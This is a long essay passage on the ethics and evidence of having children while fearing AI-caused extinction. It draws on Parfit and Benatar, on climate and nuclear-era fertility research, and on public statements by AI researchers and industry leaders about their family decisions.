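In the chapter *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit explains why it is hard to avoid comparing a short life with never existing, though the comparison may sound like a trick. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If someone's parents had conceived a month earlier or later, that person would never have existed, though the parents might have had a different child.

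Derek Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, though the child's life is still worth living. Most people who consider the case think she should have waited. But if she had waited, she would have had a different child, so her decision wasn't worse for the child she has. The problem is to explain what, then, is wrong with her decision.

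Parfit suggests comparing the possible children. When the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. On this view, the girl should have waited because a later child would probably have had a better life. Parfit leaves open whether bringing someone into existence can benefit them, and thinks both answers are defensible. On either answer, a life worth living is not worse for the person than never existing.

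Two of Parfit's other cases are closer to the situation of someone who fears AI. Jane has an inherited disease that will kill her painlessly at about forty, and any child of hers will have it too. Ruth has a similar disease that kills only males. She could pay for fertility treatment that would guarantee a daughter, but she saves the money, takes a one-in-two chance, and has a son who will die at about forty. Parfit sees a greater objection to Ruth's choice, even though Jane's child was certain to die early and Ruth's was not, because Ruth could have had a child without the disease. Jane could only have a child with it or no child at all.

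There may still be something wrong with Jane's choice. If everyone has a right to a full life, she has created someone whose right can't be fulfilled. Parfit says he would waive the right if he were her child, but he can't be certain that every such child would.

Waiting until the danger from AI has passed can't give a couple a long-lived child in place of a short-lived one. A child born now dies young only if humanity dies out, and in that case a couple who waited would never have a child. So if the catastrophe comes, their choice was the same as Jane's, between a child with a short life and no child, whether they had put the risk at 10% or at 50%. They may have other reasons to wait, but the objection to Ruth, that she could have chosen a healthier child, doesn't apply to them.

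The comparison with Jane makes these parents' choice look more defensible than it is, because her child gets forty years and theirs might get six. Parfit's reasoning requires only that the child's life be worth living, but that is easier to believe of a life of forty years than of one that lasts six.

This argument also excuses much less for parents who help to build AI. Their daughter would never have existed if they had decided not to have her, but she already exists when they go to work three years later. If their work makes the catastrophe more likely, it puts her in danger. In Parfit's example, someone who leaves broken glass in a wood harms the child it cuts a hundred years later. An AI researcher may have a good defence of the job, but it isn't enough that the daughter is glad to be alive.

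### Happy children and miserable ones

Parfit also describes a couple who can't decide whether to have another child. They would love the child, whose life would be well worth living, and nobody else would be worse off. He contrasts them with a woman who knows that any child she has will live only a few years, in pain that doctors can't fully relieve.

Many people think it would be wrong for the woman to have the child, but that the couple have no moral reason to have theirs. This view, called the asymmetry, fits how people usually talk, since few of us would criticise the couple for stopping at two, but it is surprisingly hard to justify. If a child's future misery is a reason not to create it, it isn't clear why a child's future happiness isn't a reason to create it. Parfit thought the best explanation depended on a principle he had to reject for other reasons.

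Someone who accepts the asymmetry has to decide whether a child who may die early is more like the happy child or the miserable one. A girl who enjoys her life until it suddenly ends at six isn't miserable. On this view, her parents did nothing wrong by having her, whether the risk was 10% or 50%, though they can't claim to have had her for her own sake. Wise goes further and thinks living is better for the child than never being born. Either view is enough for a parent to reject the complaint.

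### Whether existence is always a harm

The philosopher David Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to critics of his book *Better Never to Have Been*, defends a far more sweeping view. He thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, even for people who have happy lives. One of his arguments rests on four claims:

1. It is bad when someone is in pain.
2. It is good when someone feels pleasure.
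3. It is good when there is no pain, whether or not anyone exists to benefit.
4. When there is no pleasure, that is bad only if somebody is missing out on it.

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing in terms of pain, because a person who never exists feels none, but that existing is no better in terms of pleasure, because a person who never exists doesn't miss it. Never existing therefore has an advantage and existing has none, however much pleasure and pain the life contains. On this view, being brought into a life of eighty blissful years with one toothache would still count as a harm, though perhaps a tiny one.

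Benatar says that the four claims explain the asymmetry about happy and miserable children. He says they also explain why we are sad for distant people who suffer but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. To show that the harm is large, he adds that people overrate their own lives because they are biased towards optimism, get used to misfortune, and hardly notice troubles that everyone shares.

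One critic, Thaddeus Metz, accepts the asymmetry about creating children but explains it by a simpler rule, that it is permissible to start a life only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that the rule restates the asymmetry without explaining it. He may be right, but a couple deciding whether to have a baby could follow the rule even if it explains nothing. *Benatar and Beyond* (2023), a paper in *Utilitas*, accepts the asymmetry between pleasure and pain but denies that it implies people are better off never existing. The step from the fourth claim to the conclusion does look like the weak point, because I can think my own happiness is a gain for me without pitying people who never existed.

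If Benatar is right, having a child is wrong whatever the risk of extinction, even if it is zero, and a higher risk can change only how great the harm is. His view is therefore useless to anyone making the children argument, because it implies that all parents acted wrongly, whether they are terrified of AI or think it is harmless.

His fallback argument does depend on the odds. He says that even if the asymmetry fails, new lives are liable to serious harms, so parents are playing "Russian Roulette" with a partly loaded gun, and their children suffer the consequences. A steady risk of 10% per decade over a child's first eighteen years is equivalent to about one loaded chamber in six. A 50% risk over the first decade is equivalent to three in six.

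But someone who loses at Russian roulette already had a life and could have kept it by refusing to play. A child killed painlessly in an extinction would never have lived at all if the parents had decided not to have the child. The comparison is much stronger if the risk is that the child will suffer terribly.

### When the fear is of suffering

Wise says her argument assumes the worst case is death rather than dystopia or torture. She hasn't properly thought through the ethics of those futures and finds them very difficult to think about. She advises anyone undecided about having children to think about them more.

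Her defence of a short, good life fails in these cases. Like Jane's child, Parfit's miserable child would otherwise never have existed, but for him that would have been preferable. It also doesn't help that everyone else would suffer too. Parfit imagines two versions of the last generation in history. In one, ten people suffer agony for fifty years, and in the other, ten million suffer the same agony for a day less. He thinks the second is clearly worse. If so, parents who bring one more child into such a future make it worse.

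Even a small chance of such a life can outweigh a large chance of a good one. Suppose that a life of prolonged agony would be ten times as bad for a child as an ordinary life is good, and that these are the only two possibilities. The child's prospects are then bad on balance if the chance of agony is above about 9%. If the agony would be a hundred times as bad, the threshold falls to just under 1%. Nobody knows the right multiple, so two careful people who agree about the odds could still disagree about whether to have the child.

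A stricter parent might say that possible misery counts against having a child, while possible happiness does not count in favor of it. This would rule out ordinary births too, since any child might be miserable. A bioethicist writing for BMJ argues more cautiously that uncertainty gives people good reason not to have children, especially when they have reasonable doubts about the child's quality of life. He thinks the argument may also apply more widely, but only if one accepts some contested assumptions.

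A person's p(doom) doesn't measure how likely they think this kind of future is. In one forum discussion, someone feared that their children would suffer, and another person replied that AI would kill everyone quickly in most extinction scenarios, though they offered this only as a feeling. In another discussion, a father of four who writes about AI risk said that a "sub-community" does worry about futures full of suffering, but he thought it was small.

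A child could also suffer in less exotic ways. Wise's list of possible futures includes more war, pandemics and general chaos, which many children would survive. One of her readers doubted that it was safe to assume a reasonably happy life, and wondered what survivors of the atomic bombings and their children would say. Many people who live through disasters are still glad to be alive, so a life could be worth living even in a brutal future. But someone who thinks extinction is unlikely and sees a 30% chance of a long, violent collapse may have more reason to hesitate for their child's sake than someone who sees a 50% chance of a painless extinction.

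### What a critic would have to know

To argue on ethical grounds that a parent is insincere about AI risk, a critic has to know what the parent thinks is fair to a child, as well as how likely the parent thinks extinction is. Someone who agrees with Wise can sincerely put extinction at 50% and have three children with a clear conscience, and someone who sincerely thinks AI is almost harmless will still have none if they agree with Benatar.

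The critic could reply that worried parents *ought* to hold a stricter view, because a short life is unfair to the child. That may be right, but it would show only that these parents are acting wrongly, and people often do things they shouldn't while fully understanding the danger. The critic has a better case against a parent who has said that it would be wrong to bring a child into a world this dangerous, or that AI will probably keep people alive in torment. That parent does need to explain the choice, though the explanation may just be that they wanted a baby very much.

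## Whether fear of catastrophe changes how many children people have

The critic predicts that people who expect a disaster will stop having children, whether or not they should. AI researchers are a poor test of that prediction because the critic denies that they expect a disaster. Climate change is a better test because many people fear it, it is hard to believe that the scientists who document it secretly think it is harmless, and researchers have studied for years how it affects people's plans to have children.

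### What young Americans say about climate change

Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues (2024), in *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, surveyed 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 online between July and November 2023. They asked how much, if at all, climate change made respondents think various things, including "I'm hesitant to have children". For that statement, 52.3% answered at least moderately. Among respondents aged 18 or over, the figure was 62.5% for Democrats and 37.9% for Republicans.

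Respondents came from commercial panels of people who take surveys for a reward, not from a random sample, and the researchers weighted the answers by age, sex and race to match the census. The invitation didn't mention the climate, and only 5% dropped out when they learned that was the subject, which reduces the risk that the survey mainly attracted people who already cared about it. The Avaaz Foundation paid for the study but had no part in designing it or analysing the results. So 52% is probably a fair rough estimate of how many young Americans would give this answer.

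It is less clear what respondents meant by their answers. On the same list, 62.9% endorsed "Humanity is doomed", again at least moderately. Since only 52.3% were hesitant about having children, at least 10.6% of the sample thought humanity was doomed but weren't hesitant. That is at least one in six of those who endorsed "doomed", and at least one in four among Republicans. The true shares could be much higher, because some of the hesitant people won't have thought humanity was doomed. Taken literally, these respondents' answers contradict step 1, because they expect humanity to end and yet feel little reluctance about having a baby.

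These survey answers probably shouldn't be taken literally. Nearly 60% also said climate change made them question whether the work they put into their education would matter, but that isn't a reason to expect 60% of young Americans to drop out. Many of the answers express a mood, and the one about children may too.

### Why hesitation may not mean fewer births

People who hesitate about having children can still go on to have them. A 16-year-old who feels uneasy about having children may have more than twenty years to change her mind and will probably make the decision with a partner who has views of his own.

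A firm decision not to have children can still be conditional. In *Pregnancy intentions of young women in Canada*, an interview study of seven women aged 18 to 25, two said climate change alone was the reason they would not have children. One of them added that she might reconsider if governments around the world adopted and enforced new climate policies. A survey would record her as not intending to have children, though she may later have them. Seven interviews are too few to show how common such conditional decisions are.

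Other people who say they are hesitant would never have had children anyway. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 770 American adults under 50 who thought they were unlikely to become parents. According to *52% of Young Americans Say Climate Change Makes Them Hesitant*, a strongly partisan newsletter article, 57% of them said they simply didn't want children, and 38% cited the state of the world, other than the environment. If a woman has never wanted children and also worries about the climate, her worry may be sincere and still not change how many children she has. The article's subtitle nonetheless presents climate change, nuclear war and capitalism as the real reason birth rates are falling, which neither survey can establish.

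Fear could most easily influence people who are undecided about having children, and many people are. In *The role of climate change anxiety in shaping childrearing intentions*, a study of 441 people in British Columbia, 34.0% planned to have children, 32.9% planned not to, and 33.1% were unsure. The participants weren't typical of the province, so the even split may not hold more widely.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one in five of the hesitant Americans eventually has one child fewer than they otherwise would have, and the rest change nothing. The whole generation would then have about 0.1 fewer children per person. In a country that would otherwise average 1.6 children per woman, births would fall by about 6.5%. That is a significant drop, but far smaller than readers might expect from the 52% in the headlines.

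To measure the effect of fear on family size, researchers would need to ask young people how many children they want and how frightened they are, then count their children fifteen years later. They could then compare worried and unworried people who had started out wanting the same number. A one-time survey can't do this. Lewandowski and colleagues warn that people may give answers they think others will approve of, especially about their plans, and ask for research that connects intentions to what people later do.

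Other research on intentions agrees with their survey. *From conception to care*, a systematic review of 59 studies, reports that people who are very concerned about climate change tend to have weaker intentions to have children, particularly in Europe. *Hope and Fear*, a study of Californian adolescents, cites a 2021 survey of young people in ten countries in which 39% were hesitant to have children because of climate change. But a correlation between worry and intentions may have other causes. Young Democrats and Republicans, for example, differ in much more than their views on climate change, and some of those differences probably affect how many children they want.

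*Reproductive Intentions Affected by Perceptions of Climate Change and Attitudes toward Death* compares people who wanted children with people who didn't. The two groups did not differ significantly in how preoccupied they were with climate change. Those who wanted children worried less about its effects on their own health but were more afraid of death. Fear of death isn't the same as expecting a catastrophe, so this doesn't refute step 1, but it does suggest that wanting children is poor evidence that someone is calm.

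### Climate scientists

Senior climate scientists are a better test than teenagers, because they know the subject and most are old enough to have decided whether to have children. The Guardian's *Climate Scientists Ponder* describes a 2024 survey of lead authors and review editors of reports since 2018 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The newspaper asked 843 of them about major personal decisions they had made in response to the climate crisis, and 360 answered that question.

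Of the 97 women who replied, 17 (about 18%) had chosen to have fewer children or none, compared with 7% of the men. If the other 263 respondents were all men, about 18 men had made that choice, which brings the total to about 35 of the 360 scientists, or just under 10%. Scientists who had changed their lives because of the climate may have been more eager to reply. If none of the 483 who didn't reply had limited their families, the share would be about 4% of all 843.

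Around nine in ten of the scientists who answered did not report having fewer children, although as a group they expected temperatures to go well past international targets. This counts against the view that sincere fear reliably stops people from becoming parents. But most of the scientists did not expect everyone to die, so someone could accept that the scientists believe their own reports and still think a belief in extinction would have a much stronger effect.

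The timing weakens the test further, because most of the women interviewed had made their decisions decades earlier, when the danger was less obvious. Nearly all the respondents were over 40, and two-thirds were over 50. Lisa Schipper, who studies vulnerability to climate change at the University of Bonn, has one daughter, born in 2013. She felt more optimistic then about cutting emissions, and told the Guardian that she was only now starting to panic about her child's future. Her earlier decision to have a child isn't evidence of how she would respond to the fear she has today.

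Most of the women interviewed said they hadn't wanted to add to the world's population. Camille Parmesan, an ecologist working in France, felt a strong urge to have children but wondered thirty years ago whether to bring a child into the world people were creating. She is now 62 and glad she didn't have one. She says it was clear among ecologists at the time that population growth was harming other species. Staying childless to prevent that harm is a different motive from the one in step 1, which is to protect the child. The share of scientists who limited their families mainly out of fear for the child was therefore probably smaller than 10%.

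A few of the decisions were compromises. Shobha Maharaj, an environmental scientist from Trinidad, feared for any child's future and worried about adding another person to the planet, but her husband was very family-minded, so they agreed on one child. Researchers who asked only whether she was a parent would miss the effect of her fear.

The survey also lacks a comparison group. If climate scientists had as many children as chemists of the same age, that would suggest their knowledge made little difference, whatever reasons they give now. People explaining a decision from thirty years ago may give a tidier reason than the one they had.

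Younger people may reason differently from the senior scientists. The Guardian mentions a study of Americans aged 27 to 45 who were much more concerned about how children would fare in a changed climate than about their carbon footprint. According to the newsletter article, 96% of the 607 participants were concerned about the first and about 60% about the second. The 96% figure suggests that the study mostly reached people who were already worried. In Swedish focus groups, by contrast, few people of any age had changed their plans for having children because of the climate, or expected to.

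### Scott Alexander's reply, and where AI differs

The blogger Scott Alexander has urged people not to let climate change stop them from having children. He thinks children born in rich countries today will have lives roughly like their parents', and that parents who worry about a child's emissions can pay to offset them. He also argues that a small percentage of people staying childless for the climate will have almost no effect, since most of the action has to come from governments. And if people who care about climate change stop having children, the next generation will have fewer voters and engineers who care about it.

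Some readers disliked this last argument because it seemed to treat children as political recruits. Others objected that people would do more good by putting all the time and money they would have spent on children into climate activism. Alexander agreed, but he didn't think the people he was addressing planned to do that. He was probably right about most of them, and spending the time on their careers and friends instead would do little for the climate.

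Several parts of Alexander's reply about climate change don't apply to fear of AI, though people sometimes treat the two fears as the same problem with different causes. The most important is his claim about the quality of children's lives. Climate change does its damage unevenly and over decades, and a family in a rich country can buy an air conditioner or move away from the coast, but no family could escape human extinction in these ways. A parent who fears AI doubts that most children will live much as their parents did, so being told so can't reassure them.

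The hope that the child will help solve the problem also depends on the child having time to grow up. A baby born this year could become a climate engineer in the 2050s, when that work will surely still be needed. But if the dangerous period for AI is the next ten years, the child will be too young to help.

In another respect, AI gives people less reason than climate change does to stay childless. Some people don't have children because a child would add to emissions, but a new child doesn't make AI more dangerous. Anyone using the climate surveys to predict how people worried about AI will act should first leave out respondents who were thinking about emissions or population. The others feared for the child, and a deadlier threat may make that fear stronger.

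### National optimism and births

Fear of a specific catastrophe is hard to separate from general pessimism, which researchers have studied separately. The economists Christos Makridis and Clara Piano studied optimism and fertility in more than 140 countries over two decades. *Artificial intelligence faces a fertility test*, an essay by an enthusiast for economic growth, describes their method and results. They measured optimism by the share of people who are "thriving" in the Gallup World Poll, meaning that they rate their lives highly and expect them to improve. Countries where more people are thriving have more births, even after allowing for income, marriage, education and women's employment.

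That alone doesn't show that optimism causes births. A strong economy could make people more optimistic and also help them afford children. Makridis and Piano therefore looked for optimism that came from abroad. When people in one country have many Facebook friends in another country that becomes more optimistic, some of that optimism may spread to them. If births then rise in the first country, its own economy is a less likely explanation. They estimate that an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of people thriving goes with roughly 7% to 9% higher fertility. In a country averaging 1.6 children per woman, that would be about one extra child for every seven to nine women.

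The Facebook method assumes that friendships between countries spread mood but nothing else that affects births. Countries with many such friendships are often also linked by migration, trade and a common language. When one country's economy improves, migrants there may send more money home, and their relatives may have another baby because they can afford it. Ideas about the right family size could spread through the same links. Controlling for income removes some of these effects, but it is hard to be sure it removes them all.

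The study also measures national averages and ordinary hopes. Someone can rate their life at nine out of ten and expect a promotion while believing that AI will probably kill everyone in 2035. Gallup's question would count that person as thriving. The study therefore supports only the claim that people who feel their lives are going well and getting better probably have somewhat more children.

Makridis and Piano also report that during the recession of 2008 and 2009, fertility fell further in countries where consumers lost more confidence, after allowing for objective economic conditions. Some couples may only have postponed a birth, so we can't tell from a fall in births in one year how many children they eventually had.

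### Births under the nuclear threat

Nuclear war is a closer precedent for the risk from AI than a recession or a warming climate, because it could kill a whole family and everyone they know in a day. The American baby boom ran from 1946 to 1964, a period that included the first hydrogen bombs and the Cuban missile crisis. So birth rates can be high even under a widely understood threat of sudden destruction.

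Fear of nuclear war may still have lowered birth rates during the baby boom. Americans were also marrying young and getting richer, and without the bomb they might have had even more children. National birth rates combine people who were very afraid with people who hardly thought about the bomb, so they can't show whether the frightened ones had fewer children as a result. The baby boom does suggest that people can believe their society is in danger while it keeps having children.

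Fear of nuclear war hasn't gone away. According to the newsletter article, a 2024 YouGov poll found that 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. If that level of concern reliably stopped people from having children, about two-thirds of Americans would be unlikely to become parents.

### Fear for jobs and fear of extinction

Many Americans are already anxious about AI, but much of their anxiety is about work and money. *Artificial intelligence faces a fertility test* cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 57% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast and only 18% were optimistic about its long-term effect on society. Nearly eight in ten worried that the government had no plan to protect workers, and only a quarter felt confident about their own financial future. The essay argues that a general sense of insecurity can be enough to make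 couples delay having a child, even before anyone loses a job.

That is plausible, and the research on optimism gives it some support. If AI lowered the share of people thriving by 10 points, and if Makridis and Piano's estimate also held for declines, fertility would fall by roughly 7% to 9%. But these polls measured attitudes to AI and money rather than plans for children, so the essay's claim about births is an inference.

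Fear of extinction is also common. In the 2024 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, which ranked fifth among nine possible causes. Adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 and over. The poll was taken two years before the warnings from Anthropic researchers spread widely, so the number may be higher now, but it doesn't measure how many people have changed their plans to have children.

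Fear of losing work to AI and fear of extinction could affect births differently. A graphic designer who thinks AI will take her job may put off having a baby until she has retrained or her partner earns more, and may still have as many children as she first intended. Someone who expects extinction may see no point in waiting for a better salary, and may decide either to have a child soon or never to have one. Government childcare or income support could help the designer, but would do little for someone who expects their child to die young.

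A poll that asked only whether AI made people hesitant to have children would not distinguish people who fear losing their jobs from people who fear extinction. Many yes answers could then be mistaken for widespread belief in extinction, even if most came from people worried about paying rent. A useful survey would have to ask about jobs, extinction and other dangers separately, and also ask how many children people had wanted before they started worrying.

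### What parents told CNN

In a September 2026 CNN report by Shammas, Molly Kinder, the AI and jobs expert who stopped in the street on the way back from school, describes her fear as a parent. Kinder, who has three children, said that once she became a mother her "number one task" was to keep them alive. She said it was the first time she had felt real fear of something outside her control. She cleared her schedule that morning and wrote a long series of posts about it.

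According to Vesti.bg's version of the report, other parents sought advice on online forums, and one wrote of feeling guilty for having brought a child into this world. Feeling guilty about a child who already exists is not the same as deciding not to have one. CNN's reporter also chose people to interview because of their fear, so their accounts can't show how common the fear is or how it affects birth rates.

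Liz Black's account helps explain how someone can be afraid and have a child anyway. When she was weighing up climate change before having her son, a survey might well have counted her as hesitant. Her mother, while deciding whether to have children, had written that life was worth repeating. Black found the sentence after her mother died and had it tattooed on her arm, and it helped her decide to have a child. She now worries about AI as well, and says she has to believe that she, her husband and her child have a future.

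Having to believe something is different from thinking it likely, and a critic might be right to call this wishful thinking. But she was still afraid about the climate when she had her son, and she went ahead because she had a strong reason that outweighed her fear.

Another mother, a therapist from North Carolina, acted on her fear by travelling to Washington with Pause AI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. She showed congressional staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter and asked what they were doing about the threat. She ended every meeting in tears. Her fear would not show up in birth statistics, because her daughter was born long before it began.

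## What people worried about AI have done

Critics who use the children argument usually assume that the people who warn of extinction have children. Some do, but some have said publicly that they had only one child, or none, because of AI. The journalist Karen Hao says many people in the AI industry are childless because they don't expect the world to last.

A person's decision about having children is relevant to the argument only if they already feared AI when they made it, and it helps to know how likely they thought extinction was. Few public statements include both the timing and the likelihood. If a chief executive who thinks AI will turn out well has six children, that isn't evidence about people who think AI will kill everyone.

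### Parents who went ahead

The clearest case is an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Soares leads. In late 2022, in a forum discussion about whether timelines were too short to have children, the employee wrote that they were having a child that year. They had worked at the institute for about four years, counted themselves among "the doomiest of doom-forecasters", and offered their decision as an example of acting on their stated views. They gave no numerical estimate, but their description of themselves implies more than mild concern. They thought expecting disaster within two years would be a good reason to hold off, so they presumably didn't expect it that soon.

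Since 2011, another participant had belonged to the rationalist community, the loose network of bloggers and forum users where much of the worry about AI developed. This person described their timelines as pretty short, had two young children, didn't regret having them, and expected to have a third.

A year later, at the end of 2023, the forum discussion *Would you have a baby in 2024* began with a gloomy post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the same institute. He had wondered when the last person who would grow up to be employable at intellectual work had been born, and suggested 2016 or 2020. One parent replied that their second child was due in January and that they had been expecting longer timelines when they had their first. This case is more informative than most because the same person went ahead with a child under two different forecasts, the second more alarming than the first,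 but they gave no p(doom) for either one.

Another participant in the 2023 discussion already had four children and said that AI risk wouldn't have stopped them from becoming a parent. Someone else thought that worrying whether a child could ever do intellectual work in a world of capable AI was much like worrying that the child might have an intellectual disability, and that a person who would love the child in either case was ready to be a parent. That is a good answer to Yudkowsky's post, which was about jobs, but it doesn't help anyone who fears that the child will die.

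In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, advised people to have children in spite of the danger. This is evidence of what he recommends, but not of what he believed when he made his own choices. One of his readers at first found his opinion unreasonably strong, then decided it was probably good advice for anyone who would literally ask a blogger whether to have kids. That reasoning has some merit, because people who ask usually want a child already, so a general "yes" is more likely to suit them than to suit a random member of the public.

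The best-known worried parent appears in an essay Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023. He described a mother's grief at watching her daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that the girl wouldn't get the chance to grow up. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so the girl was probably born around 2017, when far fewer people expected dangerous AI soon. Her mother is an example of someone who had a child despite expecting extinction only if she already expected it before the girl was born. The same is true of Molly Kinder and Liz Black, the mothers in the CNN report.

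Some parents who worry about AI have changed how they raise their children. In early 2024, Julia Wise collected ideas from other parents for *Raising children on the eve of AI*. One friend thought children shouldn't build their self-image around a future career, since careers as we know them may not exist by the time the children grow up. Another parent just wanted their daughter to be happy, healthy and curious. Wise herself still sends her children to the local public school. These adjustments are small but consistent with expecting a strange future, and a critic who looks only at whether these people have children will miss them.

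### What the heads of AI companies say

The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* asked several AI company leaders whether it was still all right to have children. Business Insider published some of their answers on 30 March 2026, and most were cheerful.

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said it was "a great time to have a kid" and that she would probably have another, according to *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts on whether you should have kids*, Briefly's digest of an article. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he stayed up every night reading books about raising a child. He wasn't worried about children growing up with AI, although he said they would never be smarter than it. Yoonseo Lee, who summarised the same article for DigitalToday, adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called having children a wonderful idea.

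Sam Altman had a son in February 2025 and calls himself "extremely kid-pilled", according to VnExpress' *How tech titans raise their children in the digital age*. He has also posted on X about a $2,000 crib and a large supply of burp rags.

These leaders are poor examples to cite in reply to the children argument. Refuting step 1 requires someone who expects extinction and has a child anyway. Altman says he isn't worried about children growing up in a world with AI, and neither Daniela Amodei nor Hassabis gave a probability of disaster in their answers. Anyone would expect people who think the future is bright to have children or recommend it. The answers are also weak evidence of the leaders' private views, because the head of an AI company would badly hurt the business by telling filmgoers not to have babies.

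Dario Amodei gave the most hesitant answer. According to Lee, he said there were clear reasons to hesitate, since so much was uncertain, but advised people to do whatever they were already planning to do. He admitted that this wasn't a satisfying answer. He is the only one of the four whose odds appear on the list Axios compiled. His upper figure for things going "really, really badly" is 25%, so he sees a serious chance of catastrophe but doesn't expect it. Fortune (2025) reported that in an interview on 30 July 2025 he expressed deep anger at people who called him a "doomer".

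### People who held back

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later left OpenAI and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, took part in the same late 2022 discussion as the expectant parent from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said his shortened timelines were the reason he didn't have a second child. He had once put a 30% chance on advanced AI arriving by 2040, then raised it to more than 70%, and his timelines were shorter still by the time he wrote. He gave no p(doom) alongside these figures.

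He thought the question depended largely on whether someone was working to reduce the risk and whether a child would seriously interfere with that work. He thought both were true of him, so his stated reason had at least as much to do with his time as with the child's prospects. Anna Salamon had a similar reason for not trying for a child in about 2016, a decision she later regretted. He made his comment in 2022 and may have changed his mind since.

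Kokotajlo had one child when he wrote this. Critics who ask only whether he is a parent would list him under step 2, as someone whose family shows that he doesn't mean it, even though he had decided against having another child he would otherwise have had. The parent whose baby was due in January 2024 had also moved to shorter timelines after a first child, but chose to have another. Both would appear in a survey as worried parents.

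CNN reported in September 2026 that David Krueger has no children, partly because of AI. He is the clearest case of a prominent researcher doing what step 1 predicts. Since AI was reportedly only part of the reason, he might not have had children even if it had never worried him.

Some less prominent people also describe mixed reasons. A 34-year-old reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 advice said that because of AI they were saving less for retirement, no longer putting off things they wanted to do before dying, and less likely to have biological children. But the couple wouldn't be ready for at least three years, the partner was older, and the chances had been low to begin with, so AI probably only lowered them somewhat further. Adoption had become more likely.

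In *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a participant who expected superintelligence within five years said this was no time to create a life. The same participant had long opposed creating lives under present human conditions, and quoted their own 2012 advice to hold off until humanity better understood what it could hope for from existence. Short timelines fitted this older view, so the comment isn't clear evidence that fear of AI prevented a birth.

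### Nikola Jurkovic and his commenters

The fullest public account of someone giving up on a family because of AI is Nikola Jurkovic's *Mourning a life without AI*, published in November 2025. Jurkovic thinks the world as we know it is unlikely to last another decade. He had hoped to raise a family in a world similar to the present one, and now thinks he probably won't.

In the essay he says it is more likely than not that AI will have killed everyone within 20 years. In the comments he puts his p(doom) at about two in three, and the chance of superintelligence within his lifetime at about 85%. If all of that two-in-three risk were spread evenly over the 20 years, a child born when he wrote would have about a 37% chance of reaching eighteen. If the risk over 20 years were only one in two, the chance would be about 54%.

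Jurkovic has another reason besides fear of extinction. He thinks AI might create a utopia in which people live for billions of years, which makes his own expected lifespan enormous. By the same calculation, a child of his would have an enormous expected lifespan too. He says he finds it hard to feel this way, and that he would be very scared to press a button that had a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of sending him to utopia.

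He wouldn't simulate a family in the utopia either. A family in a computer simulation of the old world would feel less real to him, and if the simulated children could suffer, he thinks it would be wrong to put them in a world so much worse than the one outside. So he doesn't expect to have kids "in this world or the next". He is mourning, in part, an ordinary life, which he expects to lose even if everyone survives.

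The essay's most persistent critic in the comments was a woman called Nina. Jurkovic's blog was subtitled "I won't get to raise a family because of AGI", and she said he should change "won't get to" to "don't want to". She thought he had a better than 90% chance of having children and raising them in a fairly normal way if he tried. She said his children's world would differ greatly from his own, but his parents had also raised him for a world very unlike the one they grew up in.

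Jurkovic replied that by having a family he meant raising children from birth to about eighteen. If everyone died within 19 years, he would be "literally stopped" from doing that. If raising a child for one year counted as having a family, he agreed that AI probably wouldn't stop him, since he put the chance of doom in the next two years below 20%.

Their forecasts turned out to be far apart. Nina put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%, and the chance that it would kill everyone within a century of arriving at about 5%, though she called these very rough numbers. One commenter complained that she should have said so at the start. He compared her to someone in medieval Norway who reassures a man worried about the plague that his parents had worries too, and only later reveals that she doesn't think there is a plague. Another commenter rightly defended her, since her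 first comment had said that Jurkovic was overconfident about both superintelligence and the danger from it, though not how far she disagreed.

Nina later explained that she hadn't realised he put the chance of doom within 19 years above 50%. She had mainly meant people whose p(doom) was high but still below 50%, who could expect to raise a family. Even on his numbers, she said, he had some chance of raising a child to adulthood, 15% as she understood him, so it wasn't completely hopeless if he really wanted to. Someone else objected that a couple can reasonably say they can't have children if their genes would probably kill any child at age three, even though they could conceive one.

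*Mourning a life without AI* is more careful on this point than the subtitle. In it, Jurkovic writes that he *probably* won't get to raise a family in a world like ours, which is fair given his forecast. But Nina was right that a forecast like his doesn't settle whether he should have children. Another participant thought it was a valid choice to have a child one expected to die at 10 or 20, and would "like to lose a war with one more person on my team". That participant wasn't having a family either, but the reason was that they were busy and couldn't afford much childcare. They would strongly consider it if they had a million dollars.

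Another commenter was postponing having children. They thought they would hate feeling unable to protect a baby from a hostile superintelligence, especially since caring for the baby would leave them less able to help prevent the disaster. They were excited to become a parent once the danger had passed, if it did.

### Karen Hao's claim about the industry

In The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (August 2025), the interviewer wondered whether the people running AI companies cared about their own children's future. Hao, who began reporting on OpenAI in 2019 and wrote *Empire of AI*, replied that "many of them choose not to have children" because they don't think the world will be around much longer.

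If she is right, step 2 is false for a significant group of people near the centre of the industry. They don't have children, much as we would expect of believers under step 1, so this charge of insincerity doesn't apply to them.

The interview contains no evidence for the claim. Hao doesn't name anyone, say who told her or give a number, so "many" could mean six people or six hundred. She has interviewed many people in the industry and may well have heard this from several of them, and people often tell reporters such things on condition that they aren't named.

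It is also unclear whom she meant. The headline refers to "AI tech bosses", and the interviewer had just been discussing companies and their highly paid researchers. Altman, the main subject of her book, had become a father six months earlier, and VnExpress mentions that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has three daughters. Two examples don't disprove a claim about "many", but they suggest that it doesn't apply to the most famous bosses.

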